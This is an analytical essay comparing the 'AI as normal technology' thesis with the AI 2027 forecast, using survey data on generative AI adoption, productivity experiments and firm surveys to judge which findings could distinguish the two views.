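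That concession is large, because the normal-technology thesis mostly predicts the pace of economic effects. The remaining dispute is partly over the word "normal", but oliviahelens also doubts that people will always have something to add to AI, and offers chess as a precedent. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and argued for two decades that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. The blogger says the human had become useless by around 2013. Chess has exact rules and mistakes in it do no harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to win quickly there. The precedent is a good reason to doubt that human-AI teams will always do better than AI alone, but it is only weak evidence that people will soon have nothing to add in law or management.

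I also think slow uptake can be evidence about AI itself. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, describes a slow and a fast scenario and lists signs that would tell them apart. In the fast scenario, AI becomes flexible enough to step into a job as a new employee would, so it spreads beyond the early adopters who are willing to rearrange their work around it. Newman agrees that regulation and entrenched interests could delay adoption even if AI progress doesn't slow. But if firms fail to adopt AI out of mere inertia, he sees that as a possible sign that AI is still not very flexible.

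It matters why an organization is slow to adopt AI. A hospital's delay while it waits for a regulator is evidence about regulation, but if a firm has the money, permission and wish to use an AI agent and still cannot get it to work, the delay is evidence about the agent. Surveys that report only how many firms use AI cannot separate these cases.

### The agreement of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements between the two camps about the near term. To everyone's surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which he and the others rewrote until it represented both camps. Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground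 between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The most important agreement between the two views is that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. This is because, until then, people whose task is automated can probably switch to another. Similarly, when AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up only moderately. Strong AGI would end this pattern because it would, by definition, also be better than people at switching to new tasks. The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier if it spends a long time being as good as top humans at most jobs but not all.

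The dispute is therefore mostly about when strong AGI arrives and by what route. *AI 2027* presents today's systems as its forerunners. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can develop it in a lab, for instance by training ever-larger language models. They regard it as a property of a system and its surroundings together, which only a long feedback loop with the real world could produce.

Both camps also expected AI to do extremely well on tests. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of 2025. Progress has been at least that fast. In May 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) said that models had started to saturate most major benchmarks, and proposed testing AI instead on long, messy real-world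 tasks, such as building and shipping a product. The camps disagree about what a saturated benchmark means. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an AI that can fix software faults in a test still may not be able to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* camp accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but thinks it is smaller, and it treats some benchmarks, especially those built from AI research tasks, as important evidence.

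The joint statement predicts that in early 2029 the world will look basically like the present, with people still doing most things and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science is already in doubt because, as oliviahelens points out, OpenAI has announced that one of its models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Someone could object that mathematics, unlike experimental science, doesn't need materials and time outside a computer. Still, both camps made the forecast, so its failure would count against both. It would probably count somewhat more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the *AI 2027* camp had agreed to the picture of 2029 "only barely".

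That narrow agreement may not have lasted. In the joint statement, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035, all later than the dates they had given in April 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the "Automated Coder" then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount, and in mid-2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. An Automated Coder is not strong AGI, and most streets might look the same six months after one appeared. But someone who expects it in mid-2028 has less reason than before to expect 2029 to be an ordinary year.

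The camps also agree on much of policy. They say that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human values and that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They also think governments should watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement. These agreements are useful to governments but don't help anyone find out which view is right.

### Which findings can move a belief

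Because the two views predict some of the same things, a finding can fit the normal-technology thesis well and still barely raise its probability. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives the normal-technology thesis and the rapid-transformation view 50 percent each, then learns that American output per hour grew by less than 2.5 percent in 2027. Suppose also that this finding had a probability of 0.8 under the normal-technology thesis and 0.7 under the rival view. Multiplying each probability by the starting 50 percent gives 0.40 and 0.35, so the normal-technology thesis now has 0.40 out of a total of 0.75, or about 53 percent.

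Suppose that within two years of some new model, most American insurers let AI settle large claims with no human review. Say this had a probability of 0.02 on the normal-technology thesis and 0.3 on the rival view. The same steps give 0.01 and 0.15, and belief in the thesis falls from 50 percent to about 6. It falls this far because the event was fifteen times as probable on the rival view, even though a probability below one in three is too low to count as a prediction. If the two years pass without this happening, belief in the thesis rises only to about 58 percent.

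Ten weak findings like the one about output per hour would raise belief in the thesis to about 79 percent if they were independent, but such findings rarely are. Ten surveys that all find modest use of AI in the same year are closer to one finding than to ten. Even after ten independent findings, the news about the insurers would lower belief to about 20 percent. The example also assumes that one of the two views must be right, but AI progress could stall or take a course that neither side has described.

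Economic growth is a weak test for the same reason. Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, as well as AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, about the future of the American economy. One scenario described very rapid progress by 2030, with AI surpassing freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, while robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5 percent, and only 3.5 percent if the scenario happened.

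A difference of one percentage point would be hard to attribute to AI, since a recession or a trade war could easily hide it. The economists were also very unsure. Their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1 to 7 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. *AI 2027* presumably implies growth far above 3.5 percent from such machines, so growth figures would become a good test once the machines existed. Karger and colleagues also find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will come, so even a dramatic advance in AI would not settle the matter for many economists.

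The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, grades the scenario against events, and by mid-2026 it judged that reality was moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. An earlier grading put the figure at 65 percent, but Second Thoughts pointed out that this mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. AI companies' revenue was at 80 percent of the predicted level, but the speed-up that AI gave programmers, which bears much more directly on the dispute, was at only 17 percent. The scenario correctly predicted high benchmark scores, but Narayanan and Kapoor also signed a statement saying they expected them.

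The table sorts possible observations by how well they separate the two views. The judgments in it are rough.

| Observation | On the normal-technology thesis | On the rapid-transformation view | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on most existing benchmarks | Expected by about 2028 | Expected by about 2028 | Almost none |
| Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots | Expected, mostly for a small share of working hours | Expected | Almost none |
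| National growth stays within its usual range until 2029 | Expected | Likely, because the large effects come later | Little |
| AI still fails at simple errands in 2029 | Expected | Not very surprising | Little |
| Hospitals or courts let AI decide without review within a year or two of its becoming capable | Very improbable | Plausible | Strong, for rapid transformation |
| AI trained almost entirely in simulation does a messy real-world job reliably | Very improbable | Plausible | Strong, for rapid transformation |
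| AI does most AI research, and ordinary firms reorganize around the resulting models within a few years | Very improbable | Expected | Strong, for rapid transformation |
| AI does most AI research, and ordinary firms change no faster than before for many years | Expected | Improbable | Strong, for normal technology |
| Reliable agents exist in some field, and most firms in it work the same way five years later | Expected | Improbable | Strong, for normal technology |

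Automated AI research appears in two rows because it no longer separates the views well on its own, now that Narayanan accepts that it could come soon. The predictions in the last two rows also take a long time to test. If reliable agents reached accounting in 2027, a rush by accounting firms to reorganize would be visible by 2029, but nobody could confirm until 2032 that they had failed to reorganize.

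## How fast people and firms have taken up generative AI

Both camps expected hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots, but they disagree about how much those people use them and for what. People who argue that AI is spreading at record speed usually start with a chart on which ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix.

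*After the ChatGPT Moment*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes a fuller version of this argument. Epoch looked at how long American households took to acquire electricity, telephones, microwaves and other goods. Those that eventually reached 70 percent of households took about 40 years to do so around 1900 and about 17 years around 2000. If the trend had continued, a technology launched in 2022 would have needed about 8 years to reach 10 percent and more than 10 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch estimates from web traffic that a tenth of Americans used ChatGPT every week within two years, and nearly a third did about six months later. Epoch concedes that it is comparing individuals with households. Depth of use also differs, since a home with electricity uses it all day, but a weekly user of ChatGPT may ask it one question.

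In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the chart comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of other apps. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until other people join, Spotify began as an invitation-only service, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Threads, a social media app, grew about as fast as ChatGPT at first and then became "something of a dud". Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. These are good objections, but Narayanan and Kapoor also say that growth slowed, with ChatGPT taking roughly another year to get from 100 to 200 million users, which is misleading about what came later. Epoch AI's table, which draws on press reports, lists 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million in December and 500 million in April 2025. The counts may define a user differently,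 but growth clearly picked up again after the first curious users had tried the product. The number of paying users grew more slowly, falling from about 5 percent of the total to about 4 percent, so most of the newcomers were using weaker models than the ones that made the news.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that deployment is not diffusion. Their best-known example is that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used "thinking" models on a given day. But the guide reports that GPT-5, which chooses a model automatically, dramatically increased the use of thinking models. The 1 percent figure therefore partly measured how many people would pick a different model from a menu, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with a single release. The figure is good evidence that access alone does not lead to use, but weaker evidence that use has to grow slowly.

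Some researchers count access as adoption. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people speak a language that at least one ready-to-use conversational model covers. It finds "hyper-growth" in this number, without the slow start of mobile phones and personal computers. The measure includes people who have never opened a chatbot, whereas phones spread only when someone bought them.

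*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that gave workers at many firms access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. These workers used it in 6.3 percent of the weeks that followed at the firm with the lowest use, and in 75 percent at the firm with the highest.

### What people tell surveys

The most detailed American figures come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who added questions about generative AI to their Real-Time Population Survey in August 2024. They surveyed 4,682 people aged 18 to 64 in that round and have repeated the survey every quarter. The sample is not random, because a commercial firm recruits the respondents online and pays them a few dollars. The economists weight the answers to match the government's monthly employment survey. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues,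 2026) reports that the results also match official figures for earnings, job tenure and work from home, which the economists did not use to choose the sample. Their estimate of ChatGPT use is close to that of a survey that drew home addresses at random and included people without internet access. These checks reduce, but don't remove, the worry that people who answer online surveys are unusually fond of AI.

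*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) draws on a survey that asks people with jobs "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then whether they use it outside the job. Anyone who says yes to either question counts as a user, however rarely they use it. Users made up 44.6 percent of working-age adults in August 2024, 54.5 percent a year later and 61.8 percent in May 2026. Use for work rose from 33 to 45 percent over the same period. Overall use has grown by close to ten percentage points a year, with no sign yet of slowing.

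Bick and colleagues originally reported the August 2024 result as 39.4 percent in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor cite this figure as 40 percent in their essay. The current series is five points higher for the same month, a difference of about half a year's growth, so comparing the original figure with later ones from the current series exaggerates the increase.

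The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which collects results from several surveys, also gives the figure of 62 percent for May 2026. That number almost certainly comes from Bick and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result. The paper also reports that nearly 90 percent of users use generative AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day, which would make daily users roughly 15 percent of working-age adults.

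Other surveys give quite different levels of AI use at work. Gallup asked 23,717 American employees in February 2026 how often they used AI in their role, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*. The Federal Reserve added a question about generative AI to its annual household survey in October 2025, and The Washington Times (2026) reported the result. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a two-year study by Gallup and two nonprofit groups. The table's Real-Time Population Survey figures come from Bick and colleagues and from *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog.

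| Who asked | When | What counts as use | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve (The Washington Times) | October 2025 | Generative AI on the job | About 25% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (Bick and colleagues) | November 2025 | Generative AI for the job, at any frequency | 41% |
| Gallup (TechRadar) | February 2026 | AI at work in any capacity | 50% |
| Gallup (TechRadar) | February 2026 | AI at work a few times a week or more | 28% |
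| Gallup (TechRadar) | February 2026 | AI at work every day | 13% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (The FRED Blog) | May 2026 | Generative AI for work in the past week | 39% |
| Gallup and partners (Chalfant) | Published October 2026 | AI at least weekly | 28% |

The Federal Reserve's figure and the Real-Time Population Survey's are a month apart but differ by 16 points. Use cannot have grown that much in a month, so differences in sample and wording must account for most of the gap. Broad wording can also lead people to count tools that aren't generative AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) estimates the adoption of generative AI from a 2024 European workplace survey, which asked about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". A worker could say yes because of a scheduling program.

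For these reasons, the trend within a single survey is more reliable evidence than the level of use it reports. But the trends also differ between surveys. According to the Stanford monitor, Gallup and Bick and colleagues both find rising use at work, while Hartley and colleagues find a recent decline.

### Widespread but shallow

Since August 2025, Bick and colleagues have also asked workers which parts of their jobs they use AI for. They show each respondent the ten most important tasks that a Labor Department database lists for their occupation, then ask which ones the person does and which ones AI regularly helps with. Nearly 14,000 workers had answered by May 2026.

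They call the result "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but only about 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate above half. The highest rate is 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. In their summary for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), they report that 17 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, whereas a common measure of what AI could help with predicts 61 percent. Privacy rules probably account for some of the gap. By contrast, almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice what the same kind of measure predicts.

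In most occupations, some people use AI and others with nearly the same job do not, although all of them could open the same chatbot. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the difference between the two groups cannot come from the model. Bick and colleagues think it comes partly from experience. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Keen people may have started earlier, but workers whose jobs suit AI also use it more at home, which enthusiasm alone would not explain so easily. If Bick and colleagues are right that people learn the tool once and then apply it elsewhere, people will keep using it for more tasks even if the models do not improve.

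Generative AI use is growing quickly in some groups. The share of managers using it for work rose from 50 to 72 percent in the year to mid-2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). In science occupations, the share of working hours assisted by AI rose from 3.9 to 10.1 percent over the same year. But it had been 12.7 percent in the quarter before the last, so the sample is probably too small to show more than the direction of change.

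Students have adopted generative AI more widely than almost any group of workers. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont between December 2024 and February 2025, two years after ChatGPT appeared, and found that 82.5 percent used generative AI for their studies. But only 10.6 percent used it daily or almost daily, and nearly as many used it a few times a semester as a few times a week. Only about a quarter of the students responded, but a separate student-run survey found that 85 percent used it. Students don't need an employer's permission, new equipment or colleagues who work the same way, so a college gives a fair picture of how fast AI spreads when few of the usual barriers exist.

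Unlike surveys, AI companies' records show what people actually do with AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Coding made up 36 percent of use. The share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, 77 percent of use followed an automation pattern.

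These records cover only Anthropic's customers, and no company's logs include people who don't use AI. It is also hard to match a chat in the logs to a job. Bick and colleagues examined a study of ChatGPT logs in which software classified more than 15 percent of chats as editing documents, although only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation that lists editing as a separate task. Most people who edit do so as part of writing a report or a legal document. Logs are therefore poor evidence of how far AI has spread, though they are good evidence of how people work with it.

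Much of what Appel and colleagues find fits the normal-technology thesis, although they call the speed of AI's adoption unprecedented. Singapore's share of Claude use is 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while India's is 0.27 times its share. They also suggest that some firms will need to spend heavily on reorganizing their data before AI can do complex work for them.

Hours of use become a less accurate measure of AI use as people delegate more work to it. A worker who spends five minutes instructing an agent and then does something else while it works for three hours is counted as using AI for only five minutes. Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, measured how common delegation is. New consumer agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, create the same problem outside work. The number of people who set one up measures adoption, but diffusion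 depends on how many errands they hand over and whether they stop checking the results.

### Firms

The normal-technology thesis depends more on adoption by organizations than by individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a representative US Census Bureau survey of American firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting, and firms expected this rate to reach 22 percent within six months. Weighted by number of employees, the rate was 32 percent. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60 percent.

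About 57 percent of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing. Bonney and colleagues also found workers using AI in firms that had not adopted it in any function. This helps explain the gap between the 18 percent of firms and the 41 percent of workers that Allen (2026) compares in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The firm rate grew by 68 percent in the year to September, but the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so that series can't be extended to the newer figure.

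*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms were using AI, about 50 points more than in the survey above. But the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm so far. In both surveys, most firms don't use AI for much.

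In the Stanford monitor's most recent round, from May to July 2026, executives in seven countries expected little further spread. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. In most of the countries, firms forecast a fall in their use of generative AI. These forecasts don't strongly support the thesis, because few executives would foresee a sudden change in what AI can do. If the rapid-transformation view were right, executives would make much the same forecasts and turn out to be wrong.

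### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Bick and colleagues compare technologies by the number of years since each one's first mass-market product. They count from the IBM PC in August 1981 for the personal computer, the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and ChatGPT for generative AI. In the original figures, nearly 40 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI after two years. About 20 percent used the internet after two years, and about 20 percent used a PC after three. The internet took around five years to reach 40 percent, and the PC took around twelve. PC use was at 66 percent after twenty years, and generative AI use was at 62 percent after three and a half.

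Generative AI has gained users faster than the PC or the internet did. But Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that it had spread through workplaces only about as fast as the PC had.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive, whereas people can try a chatbot for free on a device they already own. In the guide, they describe someone in the 1990s who couldn't afford a computer at first but learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house, and so had some practice by the time prices fell. With AI, people don't have that time to learn gradually and must decide about each new ability as soon as they hear of it, which Narayanan and Kapoor think makes adoption feel much faster than it is.

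AI's low price makes the number of users weaker evidence of how much people value it, because people will try almost anything free. The number is still useful evidence of how fast AI can spread, because the low price removes one of the obstacles that delayed earlier technologies. Research on American factories found that electricity raised productivity early wherever it was cheap, and anyone who thinks price explains most of the delay in adopting earlier technologies should expect AI to spread quickly.

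Prices give a rough test of what limits AI use. Companies have sharply cut what they charge for a given level of ability, and use has deepened, but far less than in proportion. Appel and colleagues find that businesses that use Claude through its API are not very sensitive to price, and that the tasks they use it for most tend to cost more. Learning, reliability and the way firms organize work are more likely than price to be holding back use now, and these are the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize.

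Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection of the two is about intensity of use. Someone who bought a computer in 1984 probably used it for more than a few minutes a week. They conclude that generative AI may well have spread "much slower" than the PC, depending on the measure. But they give no figures for how many hours early PC owners used their machines, so this remains a plausible guess.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), a scholar of technology studies calls adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". In this account, hype makes people experiment, a few early adopters show what is possible, and everyone else keeps what proves useful and forgets the rest. Bick and colleagues' evidence about learning fits that description. But the talk describes how people adopt a tool, and that process can be normal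 and still run several times faster than it used to.

### From hours to productivity

The essay uses these surveys to estimate AI's economic effect so far. In 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of American work hours. They took 25 percent as the typical productivity gain in those hours, the median from several experiments on particular tasks. If AI assists 3.5 percent of hours, output per hour rises by 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875 percent. At the low end, it rises by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor use this range to show that a 40 percent adoption rate can mean only a small gain in productivity.

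A later estimate by Bick and colleagues changed both ends of the range, putting the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in late 2024 at between 1 and 7 percent. The FRED Blog gives single figures of 4.1 percent near the start of the series and 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Workers' own estimates put the productivity gain at 33 percent for each hour they use AI, an alternative to the 25 percent from experiments, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025).

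| Period and estimate | Work hours assisted | Gain in those hours | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, the essay's range | 0.5% to 3.5% | 25% | 0.125% to 0.875% |
| Late 2024, later range | 1% to 7% | 25% | 0.25% to 1.75% |
| Near the start of the series | 4.1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Mid-2026, workers' own estimate of the gain | 6.3% | 33% | 2.1% |

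Much of the gap between the essay's figures and the latest ones comes from a change in the estimate, since the 4.1 percent figure is already above the top of the essay's range. Real growth since then has been about 50 percent.

For a more direct measure, the survey in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) also asks people who used AI for work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the reported savings were 1.4 percent of work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in mid-2026. This agrees well with the last row of the table, which is not surprising because both rely on what workers believe about themselves. In Census Bureau data, about a third of workers who used AI in the last week said they completed tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler, 2026, *About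 a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*).

The estimate could be too high because the experiments mostly studied tasks that AI was likely to help with, while people also use it for many others. Workers may also overestimate the time they save or spend it on something other than work, and the time saved may not increase employers' output. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out improvements in quality and most of the work that agents do unattended. The question about time saved should cover some of that work, but its top answer is "more than 4 additional hours", so the responses don't distinguish between saving five hours and saving twenty.

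Taken at face value, the time saved has grown by about half a percentage point of all work hours a year. That is much less than *AI 2027* describes. But output per hour in the United States normally grows by only one or two percent a year, so half a point from a single technology, within four years of its launch, would be a large contribution if all of it showed up in the national statistics. The arithmetic in *AI as Normal Technology* supports its point less well than it did in April 2025.

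### A result that would count against the thesis

The number of users is now almost useless as a test, because both views allow for nearly everyone using AI. The share of work hours that AI assists is a better test, because it gives little weight to people who tried a chatbot once and Bick and colleagues publish it regularly. In the second quarter of 2029, that share will be 10 or 11 percent if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or 13 to 15 percent if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

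A reading of 25 percent or more for all American workers in that quarter would count heavily against the normal-technology thesis. It would mean use had quadrupled in three years. Even if 60 percent of workers used AI every week, they would have to use it in more than 40 percent of their hours, and those workers would include nurses, drivers and cooks as well as programmers. People and firms would have had to learn and reorganize much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think they can. A reading of 10 percent would support the thesis only slightly, since the rapid-transformation view also allows ordinary offices to change little before the large effects begin.

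## From gains on single tasks to gains for firms and countries

The estimate that AI already adds one or two percent to American output per hour assumes that workers get about 25 percent more done in the hours when they use it. The 25 percent figure comes from experiments on single tasks and is probably a fair summary of them. But a firm can save a quarter of the time on a task and still see almost no gain in its accounts.

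### What the experiments measured

Most of the well-known numbers from outside software come from a few early studies, which Rinehart (2026) summarized for a US Senate committee, along with newer work, in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. In one of them, the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant ran on an early OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation. Agents who had it resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained about 34 percent, while experienced ones gained little. Agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit. Of the early studies, this one comes closest to measuring what an employer cares about, because the agents were doing their ordinary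 jobs and resolving issues is more or less what they were hired to do.

Noy and Zhang ran an online experiment with 453 college-educated workers, who did writing tasks typical of their occupations. Those with access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, took about 40 percent less time, and their work scored 18 percent higher for quality. The tasks were short and self-contained, and did not include related work such as interviewing a client beforehand or defending the text at a meeting afterwards.

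Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some management consultants GPT-4 and had others work without it. On 18 realistic business tasks that the researchers judged to be within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced clearly better work. On a complex managerial task that the researchers thought was beyond the model, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer.

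All of these models are now obsolete. A task that GPT-4 failed at in 2023 may be easy for a model from late 2026, so the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues no longer shows which tasks AI gets wrong. It still shows that skilled people will follow an AI's wrong advice, and that risk depends less on the model's age.

Trials in legal work give a rough idea of how the gains have changed. In a 2023 trial, law students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal reasoning improved only modestly and inconsistently. In a trial published in April 2026, 137 law students did six realistic tasks with either an early reasoning model or a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. Productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent on five of the six tasks, and quality improved on at least four. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different tasks and tools, and students are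 not practicing lawyers. Still, a 25 percent gain may be too low an estimate for current models. If the true gain were 50 percent, the estimate of AI's effect on American output per hour in mid-2026 would double to about 3 percent.

Experiments inside ordinary firms have found less dramatic effects. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot covering 7,137 workers at 66 firms, those who used the tool spent 31 percent less time on email. They also had more uninterrupted time and finished shared documents sooner, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. Rinehart points out that people changed what they controlled themselves but not what required their organization to change, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

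Another field experiment fits their account less well. Researchers sorted the work of staff at the National Bank of Slovakia into types of task, and the bank then gave randomly chosen staff access to generative AI. The tool helped most with nonroutine work, which depends on judgment, synthesis and new ideas. Narayanan's model of office work assumes that AI speeds up execution and leaves decisions to people. If AI helps most with judgment, that assumption may be wrong.

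### How a 40 percent gain becomes a quarter of a percent

Suppose a market-research firm has 100 employees who together work 4,000 hours a week and spend 1,000 of those hours writing reports. The firm buys an AI tool that cuts writing time by 40 percent, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The other numbers are invented.

| What happens | Hours saved per week | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use AI for all their writing | 400 | 10% |
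| They use it for only half, because some reports are confidential or too specialized | 200 | 5% |
| They spend 50 hours checking its drafts | 150 | 3.75% |
| The firm cuts only 50 paid hours, and the rest go into longer, more polished reports | 50 | 1.25% |

Every report depends on interviews with customers and on the approval of a few senior people, who are already busy. Faster writing therefore doesn't let the firm deliver more reports, because drafts just wait longer for approval. The firm makes the same number of reports in 3,950 hours instead of 4,000, so its output per hour rises by about 1.3 percent. If offices like this one account for a fifth of the country's working hours and nothing changes elsewhere, national output per hour rises by about 0.25 percent.

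Better AI would remove some of these losses but not others. A perfectly reliable model would need no checking, and staff might trust it with every report, which would bring the saving back to 400 hours. Even if writing took no time at all, the firm would still need 3,000 hours for everything else, so output per hour could rise by at most a third. As in Narayanan's model of office work, that limit holds only as long as AI isn't used for the other tasks, here the interviews and approvals.

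Competition can hide even the 1.3 percent gain. If rival firms buy the same tool, clients will bargain the price of a report down by about as much, so the firm's sales per hour will return to their earlier level and the clients will get the benefit. Sometimes there is no overall gain, as when lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write twice as many pages and the court still delivers one judgment. Creative work may have a similar problem. In an experiment that Rinehart describes, people who received story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that judges liked better, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

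The gains can also be hard to measure. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, explain that statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue, so they underestimate real output if the price index misses a fall in prices. When one industry uses AI to supply another, the gain may appear in the customer's figures instead of the supplier's.

Economists make a similar calculation for whole countries. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu used in 2024. It estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital together:

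gain = share of the economy in tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labor's share of the value added

Acemoglu's inputs were 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent, which multiply to a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent into the same formula and got 6.8 percent. They differ most on the first two inputs, the share of tasks AI can affect, which depends on the models, and the share of those worth automating, which depends partly on firms. Acemoglu wrote that from what current models can do, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, contrasts this with Brynjolfsson's talk of "massive productivity gains".

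Acemoglu's figure is already hard to reconcile with what workers report. In the surveys by Bick and colleagues, American workers reported that AI saved them 2.2 percent of all working hours by mid-2026, more than three times Acemoglu's total for a decade. Output per hour and total factor productivity are different measures, but that explains only part of the gap. Either Acemoglu was too pessimistic, or workers overestimate their savings, or most of the saved time never becomes output. The market-research firm shows how easily the last could happen.

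### What executives say has happened

If time savings get lost inside firms, executives should see little effect on sales, and that is what they report. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. In the version that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, over 80 percent reported no effect. A March revision put the share reporting no effect at 89 percent for productivity and more than 90 percent for employment.

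Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent. To get an average, the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. On that basis, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent over three years. The method would understate a few very large gains, because a firm that had doubled its output per employee would count as 7.5 percent. But 89 percent of the answers were "no effect", and that share does not depend on the values the researchers chose.

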